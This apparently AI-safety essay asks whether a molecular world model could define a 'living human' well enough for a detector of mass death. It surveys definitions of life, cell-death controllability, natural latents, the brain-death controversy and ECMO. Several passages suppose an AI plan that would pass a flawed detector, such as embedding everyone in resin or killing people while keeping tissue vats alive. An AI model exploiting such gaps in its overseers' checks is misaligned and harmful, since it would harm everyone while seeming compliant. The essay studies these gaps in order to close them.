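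The 68 definitions fell into eight groups, and the two largest contain 45 of them. One describes life as a goal-directed system that processes information to maintain itself, and the other as a self-organising process that uses energy to stay far from equilibrium. Another group, with only two definitions, treats the line between living and nonliving as a product of the observer's perception. Overall, 54% of the definitions treat life as a matter of degree.

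The count of eight groups is not very reliable. Individually, the models found between 7 and 11 groups, and all three agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 53.7% of pairs. Bender and colleagues say that their respondents, who include two of the paper's authors, are not a representative sample. The larger problem for a detector of mass death is that the scores compare how definitions are worded, not how they apply to cases. A physicist who defines life by energy flow and a psychologist who defines it by cognition could score near 0 and still agree on which patients in Anna's hospital are alive.

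In *The problem of defining life*, Abbott and Persson (2026) scored 32 entities on about 30 criteria from textbooks and research papers. The entities included a human, a zebrafish, a snowflake and a prion (a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold). Seven were ambiguous, among them viruses, sperm and red blood cells. When Abbott and Persson counted all seven as living, a statistical procedure that used the criteria to predict whether each entity was labelled living was right for only 14 of the 32 (44%). Answering "living" every time would have been right for 24. When they counted the seven as non-living, two criteria, feeding and homeostasis (keeping a steady internal state), were enough to classify all 32 correctly.

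Neither result should carry much weight, because there were about as many criteria as entities. But the contrast suggests that a few odd cases cause much of the trouble, and more knowledge may not resolve them. In an informal survey, 40 biologists at Lund University split almost evenly on whether viruses are alive.

A detector of mass death has to distinguish living people from dead ones, which does not require deciding whether viruses are alive. Abbott and Persson distinguish "living versus non-living" from "living versus dead" and do not try to settle the second. A stone is non-living but not dead, because it was never alive. Metabolism and homeostasis bear on both distinctions. Reproduction and evolution have little to do with whether a particular individual is alive, since a mule can be alive without being able to reproduce, and no individual animal evolves. Much of the dispute over defining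 life is therefore irrelevant to whether Anna is alive or dead.

A molecular model might represent the difference between a living and a dead human even if its builders never agreed on what life is, because a human body spends years alive, dies in a comparatively short time, and never comes back to life. One of the respondents in *What Lives?* objected that "drawing a line across a continuum is always arbitrary". This is a fair worry about the origin of life, when chemistry may have turned into the first cells very gradually, but less so about human death.

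### Staying in few states

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert propose a measure that starts from the narrow limits within which organisms keep themselves. Anna's temperature and the acidity of her blood stay close to fixed values for decades, whereas a dead body can decay in countless ways. They therefore measure a system's viability by how low its entropy is. If the system will be in state x with probability p(x), its entropy is

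H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and its viability is −H. A cell that is equally likely to be in any of 8 states has an entropy of 3 bits. If it could be in any of 1,024 states, its entropy would be 10 bits and its viability lower.

Like a rock, an organism stays in few states, but it does so partly by using information about its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful only if it sustains viability in this way. They measure it by breaking the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leaving everything else unchanged, and calculating how much viability falls.

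Suppose sugar is equally likely to be to the left or the right of a bacterium, which always swims toward it and ends up in one of 8 healthy states. The bacterium's entropy is then 3 bits. If we scramble the correlation between the bacterium and the sugar's location, it swims away from the sugar half the time, starves, and decays into any of 1,024 other states. Its entropy is now 1 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 10 = 7.5 bits, where the 1 is the uncertainty about whether it starved. Losing one bit of information about the sugar therefore reduced its viability by 4.5 bits. Scrambling a rock's correlations with its surroundings would usually not reduce its viability at all.

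Viability alone would be a dangerous test for living humans. A detector that relied on it might approve a plan to embed everyone in resin, since a body in resin stays in very few states. Also requiring meaningful information rules out the resin, but a thermostat still passes, because it keeps a room within narrow limits only as long as its switch is correlated with the temperature. Using entropy at all is also a problem, because whether Anna is alive does not depend on how well anyone can predict her. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of a body, so an AI that could predict exactly how a corpse will decay would give it an entropy near 0, while a weaker AI would give the same corpse a high one.

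Another proposal, *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (2025), defines "lifeness" as the complexity of a persisting structure, added up over the structure's lifespan. It gives a program that estimates lifeness directly from the positions of moving particles, which shows that one can compute a life-like quantity without first labelling organs or cells. Measuring complexity addresses the problem of the simple thermostat, but not the problem of the resin. An Egyptian mummy is complex and has persisted for thousands of years, so the definition, taken at face value, could give it a higher score than Anna.

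### The point of no return

Viability measures how well something persists, while death also involves being unable to return to life. Ordinary models of cells handle this poorly. Nearly all include limits that a cell must stay within to survive, but according to McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), modellers have almost no systematic way of setting these limits and no principled account of where they come from. A model may therefore predict a cell's chemistry well yet contain no boundary between life and death except one its makers added by hand.

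Himeoka, Horiguchi and Kobayashi (2024), in *A theoretical basis for cell deaths*, show how to calculate a boundary. Their model describes a cell by the concentrations x of its chemicals, which change according to

dx/dt = S J(u, x)

J is the speed of each reaction, and S is the number of molecules of each chemical that each reaction makes or uses up. The controls u are mainly the activities of the cell's enzymes. A researcher chooses a set R of representative living states, such as those of a steadily growing cell. The controllable set C(R) contains every state from which some schedule of the controls leads back to R. Every state outside C(R) is dead. Himeoka and colleagues name the surface between the two regions after the Sanzu, the river that separates the living from the dead in Japanese Buddhism.

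This definition classifies a cell by what it could do, not by how active it is. A dormant spore counts as living if it can grow again, while a cell with an active metabolism counts as dead if no adjustment of its enzymes could return it to a living state.

Nobody could try out every schedule, but a fact about enzymes makes the calculation manageable. The speed of reaction r has the form

Jᵣ = uᵣ fᵣ(x) pᵣ(x)

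where the enzyme activity uᵣ cannot be negative and fᵣ(x) is always positive. The direction of the reaction therefore depends only on the sign of pᵣ(x), which the concentrations determine. An enzyme can speed a reaction up but cannot reverse it. As long as no reaction changes direction, one only has to ask whether some combination of non-negative amounts of each reaction leads from one state to another, which is a problem in linear inequalities. Longer routes consist of several such stretches, joined where a reaction reverses.

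The team applied the method to a toy metabolism that runs on ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The toy cell uses one ATP to take in a nutrient molecule and another to convert it, and then produces three. With plenty of ATP, it can continue indefinitely. If it has almost run out, it lacks the ATP for the conversion, so it lets the nutrient back out and never produces the three. The team took the well-supplied condition as the representative living state and looked for a schedule of enzyme activities that would return the depleted cell to it. They found none with up to four changes in the directions of the reactions.

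The model contains only concentrations and reactions, yet once somebody has identified a living state, the chemistry determines which states are recoverable. Locating the line between recoverable and unrecoverable states is harder in a real cell. Himeoka et al. (2025) report that realistic models of metabolism in the bacterium *E. coli* respond strongly to disturbances, unlike toy models. The method also checks the directions of reactions only at the joints of a route, so it may accept a route that is blocked partway and mistake a dead cell for a living one. For a detector of mass death, that error is worse than mistaking a living cell for a dead one.

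The boundary between alive and dead also depends on the representative living states, which the definition leaves the researcher to choose. Himeoka and colleagues illustrate their method with a standard model of two reacting chemicals. From every starting point they examined, some route leads to the state in which both concentrations are 0.6, so none of those points would be dead if that were the representative living state. But no route leads from a region of low concentrations to the state in which both are 1.5, so that whole region would be dead if the researcher chose that state instead.

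The choice of controls matters as much. In the toy metabolism, allowing negative enzyme activities would make every state reachable from every other, so no state would count as dead. Negative activities are physically impossible, so we can rule them out. It is less clear which controls to allow for a person such as Anna, though they would presumably be medical treatments. If they include every rearrangement of molecules that physics permits, hardly any intact corpse would count as dead. If they include only what her hospital can do tonight, she might count as dead there but alive in a better-equipped hospital.

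Himeoka and colleagues also place no limit on how long a recovery may take, and they assume that a cell which can recover will do so. But people need someone to treat them, so this test would wrongly accept a plan that left everyone recoverable but nobody able to provide the treatment.

### When a large-scale description predicts itself

An AI might be able to calculate such a boundary and still have no use for it. *Software in the natural world*, by Rosas and colleagues, bears on when a large-scale concept is useful. It gives the conditions under which a system's future large-scale behavior can be predicted from a large-scale description alone. For instance, a programmer can work out what a program will do next from the values of its variables, without knowing the voltages in the chip.

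In a simple form, let Xₜ be the molecular state of a body at time t, and let Zₜ = g(Xₜ) be a large-scale description computed from it. The description is self-contained if

P(Zₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) = P(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ)

so that anyone who already knows Zₜ gains nothing by looking at the molecules, as far as predicting Zₜ₊₁ is concerned.

Let Z take only the values "alive" and "dead". The condition holds for a body that has been dead for a day, because it will still be dead tomorrow whatever its molecules are doing. The condition fails for living people. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a blood clot that will kill her overnight with probability 0.5, and each of the others has a 0.001 probability of dying overnight. Someone who knows only that a patient is alive has 0.053 bits of uncertainty about whether she will be alive in the morning. Learning whether she has a clot reduces this to 0.021 bits on average.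 The reduction is tiny compared with a whole bit, but it is more than half of the original uncertainty.

A description that includes clots, infections and blood pressure comes closer to predicting its own later states, and it still determines who is alive. Doctors use roughly this organ-level description. An AI with a molecular model would need much less computation if it reconstructed something similar.

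But self-containment cannot identify the concept of being alive. A description that assigns the same value to every body is perfectly self-contained but useless. Many useful self-contained descriptions also have nothing to do with life. For example, a physicist could predict how Anna's bed rolls down a corridor from its mass and velocity, whether or not she is alive.

### One body at two times

Wentworth and Lorell give an example of a natural latent that comes closer to singling out life and death. In it, a system changes at random, step by step, for a time T. One part of its state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest changes so thoroughly that its final condition gives almost no information about its starting condition. The part that stays the same is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last, because it can be determined from either state and the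 two have almost nothing else in common.

M₀ is Anna's molecular state at ten in the evening, and M₁ is her molecular state at ten the next morning. Her water molecules change neighbours in a tiny fraction of a second, and her blood goes round her body in about a minute, so a water molecule's position in the evening is almost useless for predicting its position in the morning. Her heart beats some 40,000 times in between, and the stage of the beat at ten in the evening doesn't help predict the stage at ten in the morning. By then she has probably woken up, but she is almost certainly still alive.

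Over intervals from several hours to several years, whether she is alive or dead is one of the few things about her that usually stay the same. Over shorter intervals, other things persist too. The stage of her heartbeat largely persists over a tenth of a second, as does whether she is asleep over a minute. Over a century, everyone in the hospital dies, and the remains give little indication of who was alive at the start.

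Suppose an AI considers a body drawn at random from the hospital's wards and mortuary. The body is equally likely to be alive or dead in the evening, and a living patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying by morning. M₀ determines whether the body was alive in the evening, and M₁ very nearly does too. A body that is alive in the morning was alive the evening before, and one that is dead has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having died overnight. Given M₁, the average uncertainty about whether the body was alive in the evening falls from 1 bit to at most 0.006 bits, so "alive in the evening" is almost perfectly redundant.

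Mediation is harder to satisfy. M₀ and M₁ also share Anna's skeleton, scars and DNA sequence, which all belong to the part that persists, so being alive is only a small component of the natural latent. The natural latents theorem guarantees that a new model determines this component only if the model accounts for nearly everything the two states share. The remaining uncertainty about "alive" is at most the mediation error plus 0.012 bits. If the model leaves out the positions of a few freckles, its mediation error is already several bits, and the theorem guarantees nothing about whether Anna is alive, which is only one bit of information.

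One could avoid this by comparing cruder observations, such as the body's average temperature and its oxygen use at each time. The freckles then no longer affect the comparison, and little besides whether the body is alive connects the evening's observations to the morning's. But whoever chooses these observations already relies on knowing what living bodies do.

A better reason to expect an AI to track whether a person is alive is that few other single bits of information about that person would improve so many predictions. Wentworth and Lorell expect, though they do not prove, that a predictor with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents. Such a predictor cannot keep track of every persisting fact about Anna's body, so it has to select. Information about a freckle helps it predict a few pigment molecules, while information about whether she is alive helps it predict nearly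 all her molecules, because in a room at 20 °C a living body stays near 37 °C and a dead one cools. Whether she is alive also indicates whether her tissues will go on turning oxygen into carbon dioxide and whether bacteria will begin to break them down.

Comparing molecules at two times also answers an objection to looking for life in them at all. *Re-evaluating Boundary Conditions of the Concept of Life* (2026) suggests that the question "What is life?" may be badly put, because it treats life as a state at one moment, whereas we always experience it as change. Anna persists overnight mostly as a pattern of change. Her temperature stays level because her cells keep burning fuel, and her blood stays oxygenated because she keeps breathing.

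### Where the argument gives out

The argument depends on warmth. Far below freezing, molecules hardly move, so most of the molecular detail present in the evening is still there in the morning, and the difference between alive and dead no longer stands out as the information that persists. Some organisms can also stop their metabolism completely and restart it later, and while it is stopped a predictor has no ongoing activity to follow.

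It also does little to identify the moment of death. In the first minutes after Anna's heart stops, she may recover if someone restarts it and will die if nobody does. Her own molecules therefore don't determine what her body will be like the next morning, because that also depends on who else is in the room. A molecular model could clearly represent the two lasting conditions, alive and dead, and every step between them without marking any step as the moment of death. Two AIs could place that moment ten minutes apart and predict her condition the next morning equally well.

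The problem is harder if machines or cold can keep a body in some third condition for weeks. That condition would also persist, so tracking it would be useful for prediction, but someone would still have to decide whether to count it as alive or dead.

Finally, a living cell is not a living person. Anna loses and replaces billions of cells a day without dying. After her death, many of her cells would survive for hours, and a transplanted kidney could survive for years. Abbott and Persson observe that an organ awaiting transplant can be living or dead tissue, but leave open whether it is ever living in the full sense. A detector that applied the controllability test to cells and added up the results might approve a plan that killed everyone and kept vats of human tissue growing.

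The detector therefore has to look for what persists in a whole body, so someone must specify which molecules belong to that body. A fixed list will not work, because most of Anna's molecules are water, and she will replace nearly all of it within a few months.

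## Brain death: a working body without a working brain

Knowing which molecules belong to a body does not settle whether that body is alive. Suppose a burst blood vessel destroys Anna's entire brain while a ventilator keeps pushing air into her lungs. Her heart still beats because it generates its own rhythm as long as it gets oxygen. Her skin is pink and her kidneys make urine. She will never again think, feel or breathe on her own. Doctors in much of the world would declare her dead, though a relative holding her hand might find that very hard to believe.

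### How the signs of death came apart

Before mechanical ventilation became common, hardly anyone's body kept working for more than a few minutes after their brain stopped. The brain drives breathing, breathing supplies the heart with oxygen, and the heart supplies the brain with blood, so when one failed, the other two soon failed too. A doctor who found no pulse could infer the other two failures, and it made little practical difference which one counted as death.

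Positive-pressure ventilators, which push air into the lungs through a tube, broke this loop. The first mass-produced model appeared in 1955. A ventilator could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had stopped sending the signal to breathe. In 1954, Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, was among the first to suspect that some of these patients were in effect already dead. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors regard them as dead. The title of its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, fits the proposal awkwardly because only a living person can be in a coma.

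American law followed with the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, a model statute that a large majority of states adopted with few or no changes. Under the act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem", and doctors must determine this by accepted medical standards (Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*).

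Anna does not meet the circulatory condition while the ventilator runs, but she meets the brain condition, so she is dead under the Act. The Act does not explain why two such different events both count as death. The neurologist Bernat and his colleagues raised this objection a few months after a presidential commission published its justification of the Act in 1981. They wanted a single criterion, the loss of all brain functions. A stopped heart would then not itself be death, but it would be good evidence of death in a patient without a ventilator, because the brain soon stops too.

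### Which parts of the brain matter

The whole-brain criterion is less strict than it sounds, because it requires only that the brain's functions stop. The commission distinguished these functions, such as breathing and reflexes, which a doctor can observe in an examination, from the activities of surviving cells that no longer coordinate anything observable. An AI with a molecular model might well find living neurons in a patient who correctly meets the criterion.

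Britain uses a brainstem criterion for death. The brainstem is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Christopher Pallis, the doctor who did most to establish the criterion, stressed that consciousness and breathing both depend on the brainstem. According to Bernat, the brainstem and whole-brain criteria give nearly identical results in practice. They differ in a few patients whose brainstem is destroyed while the hemispheres above it survive.

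A consciousness-based criterion, which philosophers usually call the higher-brain criterion, counts a person as dead once they have permanently lost consciousness and cognition. It would classify people in a permanent vegetative state as dead, although they breathe without help and open their eyes. No country has adopted it. It would be hard to apply because some patients who appear unconscious have awareness that bedside examinations miss.

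Applied to six patients, the criteria give these results:

| Patient | Circulatory | Whole-brain | Brainstem | Consciousness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna asleep | alive | alive | alive | alive |
| Permanent vegetative state, breathing unaided | alive | alive | alive | dead |
| Brainstem destroyed, hemispheres spared, ventilated | alive | alive | dead | dead if consciousness cannot return |
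| No brain function except hormone release, ventilated | alive | alive, on a literal reading | dead | dead |
| No brain function at all, ventilated | alive | dead | dead | dead |
| Neither brain function nor circulation for a day | dead | dead | dead | dead |

Only the sleeping patient and the one without circulation are clear cases.

### The argument from integration

Most defenders of the whole-brain criterion regard it as more than a legal convenience. They think that it identifies the biological death of a human being, for the following reason:

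1. A human being dies when the organism permanently stops functioning as an integrated whole.
2. The brain is what integrates the human organism.
3. So when all functions of the entire brain have stopped for good, the human being has died, even if machines keep some organs going.
4. The bedside tests for brain death establish that all these functions have stopped for good.
5. So a patient who meets the tests is dead.

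The first premise explains why a person survives the loss of a leg. Bernat distinguishes the organism as a whole from the whole organism, which is the sum of its parts. The organism as a whole consists of functions that arise from the interaction of the parts and belong to no single part. Most of his opponents accept this premise. It also excludes vats of human tissue, which a test on single cells would count as living humans.

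Defenders of the second premise point to how much the brain regulates. *Death, unity, and the brain* quotes one who lists temperature, fluids, nutrition, breathing, circulation and responses to danger, and concludes that a body without a brain is "simply a preparation of unintegrated individual subsystems". On this view, Anna on her ventilator is more like a collection of donated organs than a patient.

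The argument makes a testable prediction. According to *The ethics of donation and transplantation*, if the organism has lost its integration, disorder should increase and the heart should inevitably stop within a very short time. If intensive care can sustain the body indefinitely, either the body is still integrated or integration is not what separates the living from the dead.

### Bodies that outlast the prediction

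In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases of patients whose bodies kept functioning after brain death. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* gives his counts: 161 survived one week, 67 two weeks, 32 four weeks, 15 two months and 7 more than six months. Their survival curve resembled that of terminally ill patients whom everyone regards as alive. Since then, doctors have sustained several pregnant women for weeks or months after brain death until a viable child could be born.

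In the longest case, a boy lost all brain function to meningitis at age four. His body survived for another twenty years, mostly at home, with only a ventilator and a feeding tube for support. After his heart stopped at 24, an autopsy found no identifiable nerve tissue inside his skull, so his survival can't be explained by a part of the brain that the tests had missed. Bodies in this condition have healed wounds, fought infections and kept their blood chemistry in balance.

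Such cases are rare. Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues (2024), in *Taking the pulse of brain death*, pooled 47 articles covering 1,610 patients whose bodies doctors had supported after brain death. The mean survival was 8.0 days, and the range ran from 1.6 hours to 19.5 years. The average is of limited use against Shewmon, because the second premise is a claim about what a body can do without a brain, and one well-documented exception is enough to refute it. The study is better evidence that the diagnosis is reliable. It found nine misdiagnoses. In eight of them some finding did not fit the guidelines but the outlook was just as hopeless, and the ninth patient, a newborn, recovered fully. No patient recovered after a week or more of supported survival. (Bernat is one of the study's authors, so it does not come from a neutral party, though the counts are open to checking.)

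Shewmon also tried to make "integrated" precise. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* sets out his two criteria. First, an organism must have at least one property that arises from the interaction of its parts and belongs only to the whole. Second, if one body needs less technological help than another that is definitely a living whole, the first is at least as well integrated. The boy at home needed less equipment than many conscious patients in intensive care, so by the second criterion he was alive.

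That criterion is questionable because the amount of equipment a patient needs is a poor guide to the importance of the functions it replaces. One ventilator might replace the function that matters most, while a conscious patient's pumps and drips replace several that matter less. But a defender of brain death who argues this way has to explain why breathing matters so much, and can no longer answer that it integrates the body.

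Recent transplant research provides better-monitored cases. *Targeting Immune Responses May Save Future Organ Transplants* (NYU Langone Health, 2025) describes a study in which surgeons transplanted a genetically engineered pig kidney into a brain-dead man whose family had donated his body to science. His heart beat for 61 days while the team took tissue and blood samples more often than would be safe in a living patient. His immune system attacked the kidney in three phases, around days 21, 33 and 45, each led by a different immune defence, and the team reversed the rejection with drugs. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the kidney did life-sustaining work until the researchers ended the experiment, so 61 days was not the body's limit.

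Eisenson, Seizilles de Mazancourt and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation*, report that two of these bodies lasted 63 and 37 days at NYU, and that others in the United States and China lasted between 10 and 22. Doctors had to give drugs to maintain blood pressure, replace several hormones and actively warm the bodies. *Xenotransplantation Research* adds that brain-dead bodies can become unstable and that brain death causes widespread inflammation, which makes them a poor setting for testing a pig organ.

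Both sides can use this evidence. The warming blankets and hormones took over regulation that defenders of the integration argument attribute to the brain. But no machine directed the man's immune cells to find and attack a foreign kidney. The fairest reading is that the brain does much of the integration and the rest of the body does some, so the evidence does not support a premise that makes the brain the sole integrator.

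### Whether the tests detect what the law requires

According to *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath*, qualified physicians diagnosed McMath, an American girl, as dead, but her body survived for more than four years after the death certificate. Shewmon examined her and reviewed her medical records and many videos. In his opinion, before her heart stopped in June 2018 she was minimally conscious and no longer met the criteria for brain death.

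If Shewmon is wrong that McMath was conscious, her case is another example of long survival after a diagnosis of brain death. If he is right, she was alive in 2018 by every criterion, and her case counts against the claim that the tests can establish when brain function has stopped for good, not against the whole-brain criterion. The evidence that she was conscious is largely the judgement of one expert, Shewmon, who was already a prominent critic of brain death, so it would be rash to rely heavily on it.

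The evidence about the hypothalamus is stronger. This small region at the base of the brain produces vasopressin, a hormone that stops the kidneys from losing too much water. Without it, a patient passes large amounts of dilute urine. Bernat reports that up to half of the patients who meet the American tests for brain death still release enough of the hormone to prevent this. This is probably because the hypothalamus and the nearby pituitary gland get part of their blood from outside the skull, and that supply may continue when swelling cuts off blood to the rest of the brain.

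These patients have therefore not lost "all functions of the entire brain", and the fourth premise is false as stated. The American Academy of Neurology considers the remaining function inconsequential. That is plausible as medicine, since no one thinks a person is still alive just because their brain releases vasopressin. But dismissing this function weakens the integration argument, because regulating the body's water is the kind of function that was supposed to make the brain the body's integrator.

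One remedy is to tighten the tests, for example by requiring a scan that shows no blood flow inside the skull. Bernat notes that there is little data on how accurate such scans are, and that requiring them would reduce the number of organ donors. Another remedy is to loosen the criterion so that minor brain functions may continue, which is closer to how many neurologists already think about brain death.

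### Other reasons for calling the patient dead

In a 2008 white paper, the US President's Council on Bioethics conceded that some parts of a brain-dead body still work together in an integrated way, according to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*. The Council kept the whole-brain criterion for death but no longer justified it by the loss of integration. According to *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, the new account holds that an organism is alive only while it does vital work on the outside world, obtaining from its surroundings what it needs to survive.

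Drawing breath is the obvious example of such work, which would explain why depending on a ventilator matters more than depending on other machines. Yet the boy with the feeding tube also took in what he needed, absorbing food through his gut and oxygen through his lungs. To count him as dead, the Council has to claim that the drive to breathe is vital work and digestion is not. The Council may be right, but the claim looks designed to give the result doctors had already accepted.

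Consciousness-based accounts avoid this difficulty by holding that the boy died at four, when he permanently lost the capacity for consciousness, however well his body worked afterwards. But they also imply that patients in a permanent vegetative state are dead, so their families would be burying people who still breathe. The British definition avoids that result by requiring the permanent loss of both consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Its defenders then have to explain why breathing matters in someone who will never be conscious again.

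Winston Chiong, a neurologist and philosopher, claims that death needs no strict definition. If he is right, the cases of the long survivors refute one theory of death without showing whether brain-dead patients are alive. People can tell a sleeper from a skeleton without knowing any condition that all living humans share and all dead ones lack. The ventilated Anna resembles the sleeper in some respects and the skeleton in others, and there may be no further fact about whether she is alive. *How many ways can you die?* offers some support from biology. It argues that biologists have several concepts of an organism, which imply different moments of biological death.

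Some critics instead regard brain death as a legal fiction, a false statement that the law treats as true for a practical purpose. For example, the law treats a company as a person so that it can own property. On this view Anna is alive, but the law treats her as dead so that doctors may stop treatment and surgeons may take her organs. This explains why lawmakers have tolerated a gap between the Act and the tests for so long. It explains less well why clinicians accept brain death almost without exception while philosophers criticise it, as Bernat reports from his own lectures. Clinicians could be used to the fiction, or they could be responding to something real about patients they see every day.

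An AI that chose its concepts only to predict molecules would probably group a ventilated brain-dead body with the living, as the fiction theorists do. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's mass, and most of the rest of the body is far closer to a sleeper's than to a corpse's. An AI predicting what Anna will say tomorrow would group her with the dead. The previous argument expected an AI to track life because that one bit of information improves a great many predictions, but the same reasoning now supports two different bits.

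People without medical training also mostly see the other 98%. *Brain death criterion and organ donation* quotes Stoecker on the gap between the idea of brain death and the lifelike appearance of the patients, with their rosy skin, warmth, beard growth and healing wounds. The article describes some of these signs as inaccurate. For instance, the chest moves only because the ventilator moves it.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

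In the United States, medical practice no longer matches the statute. In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Academy of Pediatrics issued a joint guideline for diagnosing brain death in adults and children. It requires functions to have stopped permanently, whereas the Act requires them to have stopped irreversibly. This difference matters more for bodies whose functions could restart. Doctors also don't have to check for hormones, and an article in Scientific American reports that no country requires them to.

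The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began work on revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 2021. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the questions before the Commission, including whether to write "permanent" into the Act and what to do about the hypothalamus. One proposal would have required "permanent coma, permanent cessation of spontaneous respiratory functions, and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes". The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* quotes this wording and rejects it, objecting that a comatose patient is by definition alive. But coma alone would not have been enough, since the proposal also required the loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes.

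The Commission stopped work in the autumn of 2023 because it feared that views of death differed too much for many states to adopt any revision. In *By Statute or by Common Law?*, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), who led the drafting, describe the effort as paused. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, the commissioners learned that a body can live for years after the diagnosis, contrary to the science on which the Act relied, and could not agree on what this implied. The 1980 wording therefore remains the model.

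Britain had an easier task, because no statute there defines death and the courts accept the medical profession's criteria. In 2025 the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges updated those criteria in *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death*, which keeps the brainstem criterion and replaces "irreversible" with "permanent". The Code has one definition of death, which doctors can confirm by signs such as decomposition, by the loss of circulation, or by examining the brain. They confirm death by examining the brain in about 1,500 patients a year. The Code explicitly allows some bodily and even neurological functions to continue after death, provided they do not indicate consciousness. India also uses a brainstem criterion, and *Brain Stem Death* (Debroy, 2026) reports that the country issued its first comprehensive national guidelines for certifying such deaths this year.

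In a Texas case from the summer of 2026, the dispute began before any diagnosis. After a two-year-old girl nearly drowned in a hotel pool, her parents sued to stop the hospital from testing her for brain death. WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026) reports that most such disputes start only after the diagnosis, and that no Texas court appeared to have ruled on whether the tests were legal. The girl's heart was beating, but she depended on a ventilator, and her father pointed to her complexion and vital signs as evidence of progress. The Associated Press' *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026) recounts that a judge granted a temporary injunction, and that she died in August when doctors removed her breathing tubes. If her brain had stopped for good in May, she would have died then under the Act's criterion, but in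 August under the circulatory criterion.

Surgeons can also separate circulation from brain function in some organ donors whose hearts have stopped. After doctors declare death, surgeons use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) reports that new guidelines are meant to protect donors in this procedure, but that bioethicists have troubling questions about it. The dead donor rule allows surgeons to take vital organs only from the dead. If death is the loss of circulation, restoring blood flow may reverse it, but if death is the loss of brain function, the donor remains dead as long as that function doesn't return.

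### When the world changes instead of the model

Ventilators and pumps changed how often the heart or the brain worked without the other, but they did not give doctors a new ontology. A doctor in 1970 thought of both organs in much the same terms as one in 1940. A small calculation with invented numbers shows that this change in frequency alone can make a translation between world models fail.

In a hypothetical population of a million bodies, half have both brain function and circulation. The other half have no brain function, and only 100 of them, all on ventilators, have circulation. The old concept of being alive, Λ, is circulatory here, so Λ is 1 if a body has circulation and 0 if it does not. X₁ is the result of a brain examination and X₂ is the result of a heart examination.

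The heart examination determines Λ exactly, and the brain examination very nearly does. A body with brain function always has circulation, and one without has it with probability 100/500,000 = 0.0002. The uncertainty that remains after the brain examination is on average

H(Λ | X₁) = ½ × 0 + ½ × h(0.0002) ≈ 0.0014 bits

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. By the natural latents theorem, any new latent that accounts for everything the two examinations have in common then determines Λ to within twice this amount, or about 0.003 bits. The total uncertainty about Λ is about 1 bit, so the old concept is almost certain to survive the shift to a new model.

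Now put 150,000 of the bodies without brain function on ventilators. The chance that such a body has circulation rises to 0.3, and

H(Λ | X₁) = ½ × h(0.3) ≈ 0.44 bits

Since 65% of the bodies have circulation, the total uncertainty is now 0.93 bits. The theorem's guarantee weakens to 0.88 bits, which is so close to that total that the guarantee is almost useless.

The theorem slightly overstates the possible uncertainty here, because the old concept coincides with one of the two observations. A direct calculation gives a maximum of 0.44 bits, which is reached if the new model tracks only brain function. Such a model satisfies the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't show which of the 500,000 bodies without brain function have a beating heart. A model that tracks only circulation satisfies the conditions equally well. If we define "alive" in each model as having the function it tracks, the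 two models classify 100 bodies differently in the first population and 150,000 in the second.

Ventilators gave the concept of "a living human" two natural successors where it used to have one, without anyone redefining a word or discovering a new particle. The safety of a translation therefore depends on the world in which someone checks it. If each of Britain's 1,500 brain-dead patients a year stayed on support for eight days, the average in Gambardella and colleagues' study, the country would have about 33 such bodies at any one time. A detector tested on that population could perform almost perfectly, and its builders would find out whether it tracks hearts or brains only if an AI's plan made such bodies common.

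## Heavy life support: a working brain with a replaced or silent body

Suppose instead that Anna's brain is healthy, but an infection has ruined her lungs and weakened her heart. Doctors can connect her to a machine for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). A pump draws blood out of a large vein and pushes it past a membrane that lets oxygen in and carbon dioxide out. If the blood then returns to a vein, the machine replaces only her lungs. If it returns to an artery, the machine also does much of her heart's work. Anna may be awake and talking with her doctors, so she is as clearly a living human as she was when she slept without a machine, even though she would fail several simple tests for being alive.

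### Life without lungs or a pulse

ECMO is normally brief. Umei, Ichiba and Sakamoto (2018), in *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis patient supported with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for 403 days*, give an average of 10.5 to 13.5 days for adults with lung failure. Their patient spent 403 days on the machine while waiting for a transplant. Shanefield, Knewitz and colleagues (2021), in *Support with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for over 1 year duration*, describe a 13-year-old boy who needed heart and lung support for 394 days. He then received a new heart and was alive two years later.

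A seven-year-old girl with severe burns depended on machines for even longer. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Intensive Care* (2016), she spent 60 days on ECMO and another 491 on a heart pump with an oxygenator attached. During those 551 days she rode a customised bike around the intensive care unit, and she eventually went home.

These are exceptional cases. *Long term outcome after respiratory ECMO and length of ECMO treatment* followed 273 patients. Of those who needed ECMO for a week or less, 74% left intensive care alive, compared with two of the six who needed it for more than 56 days.

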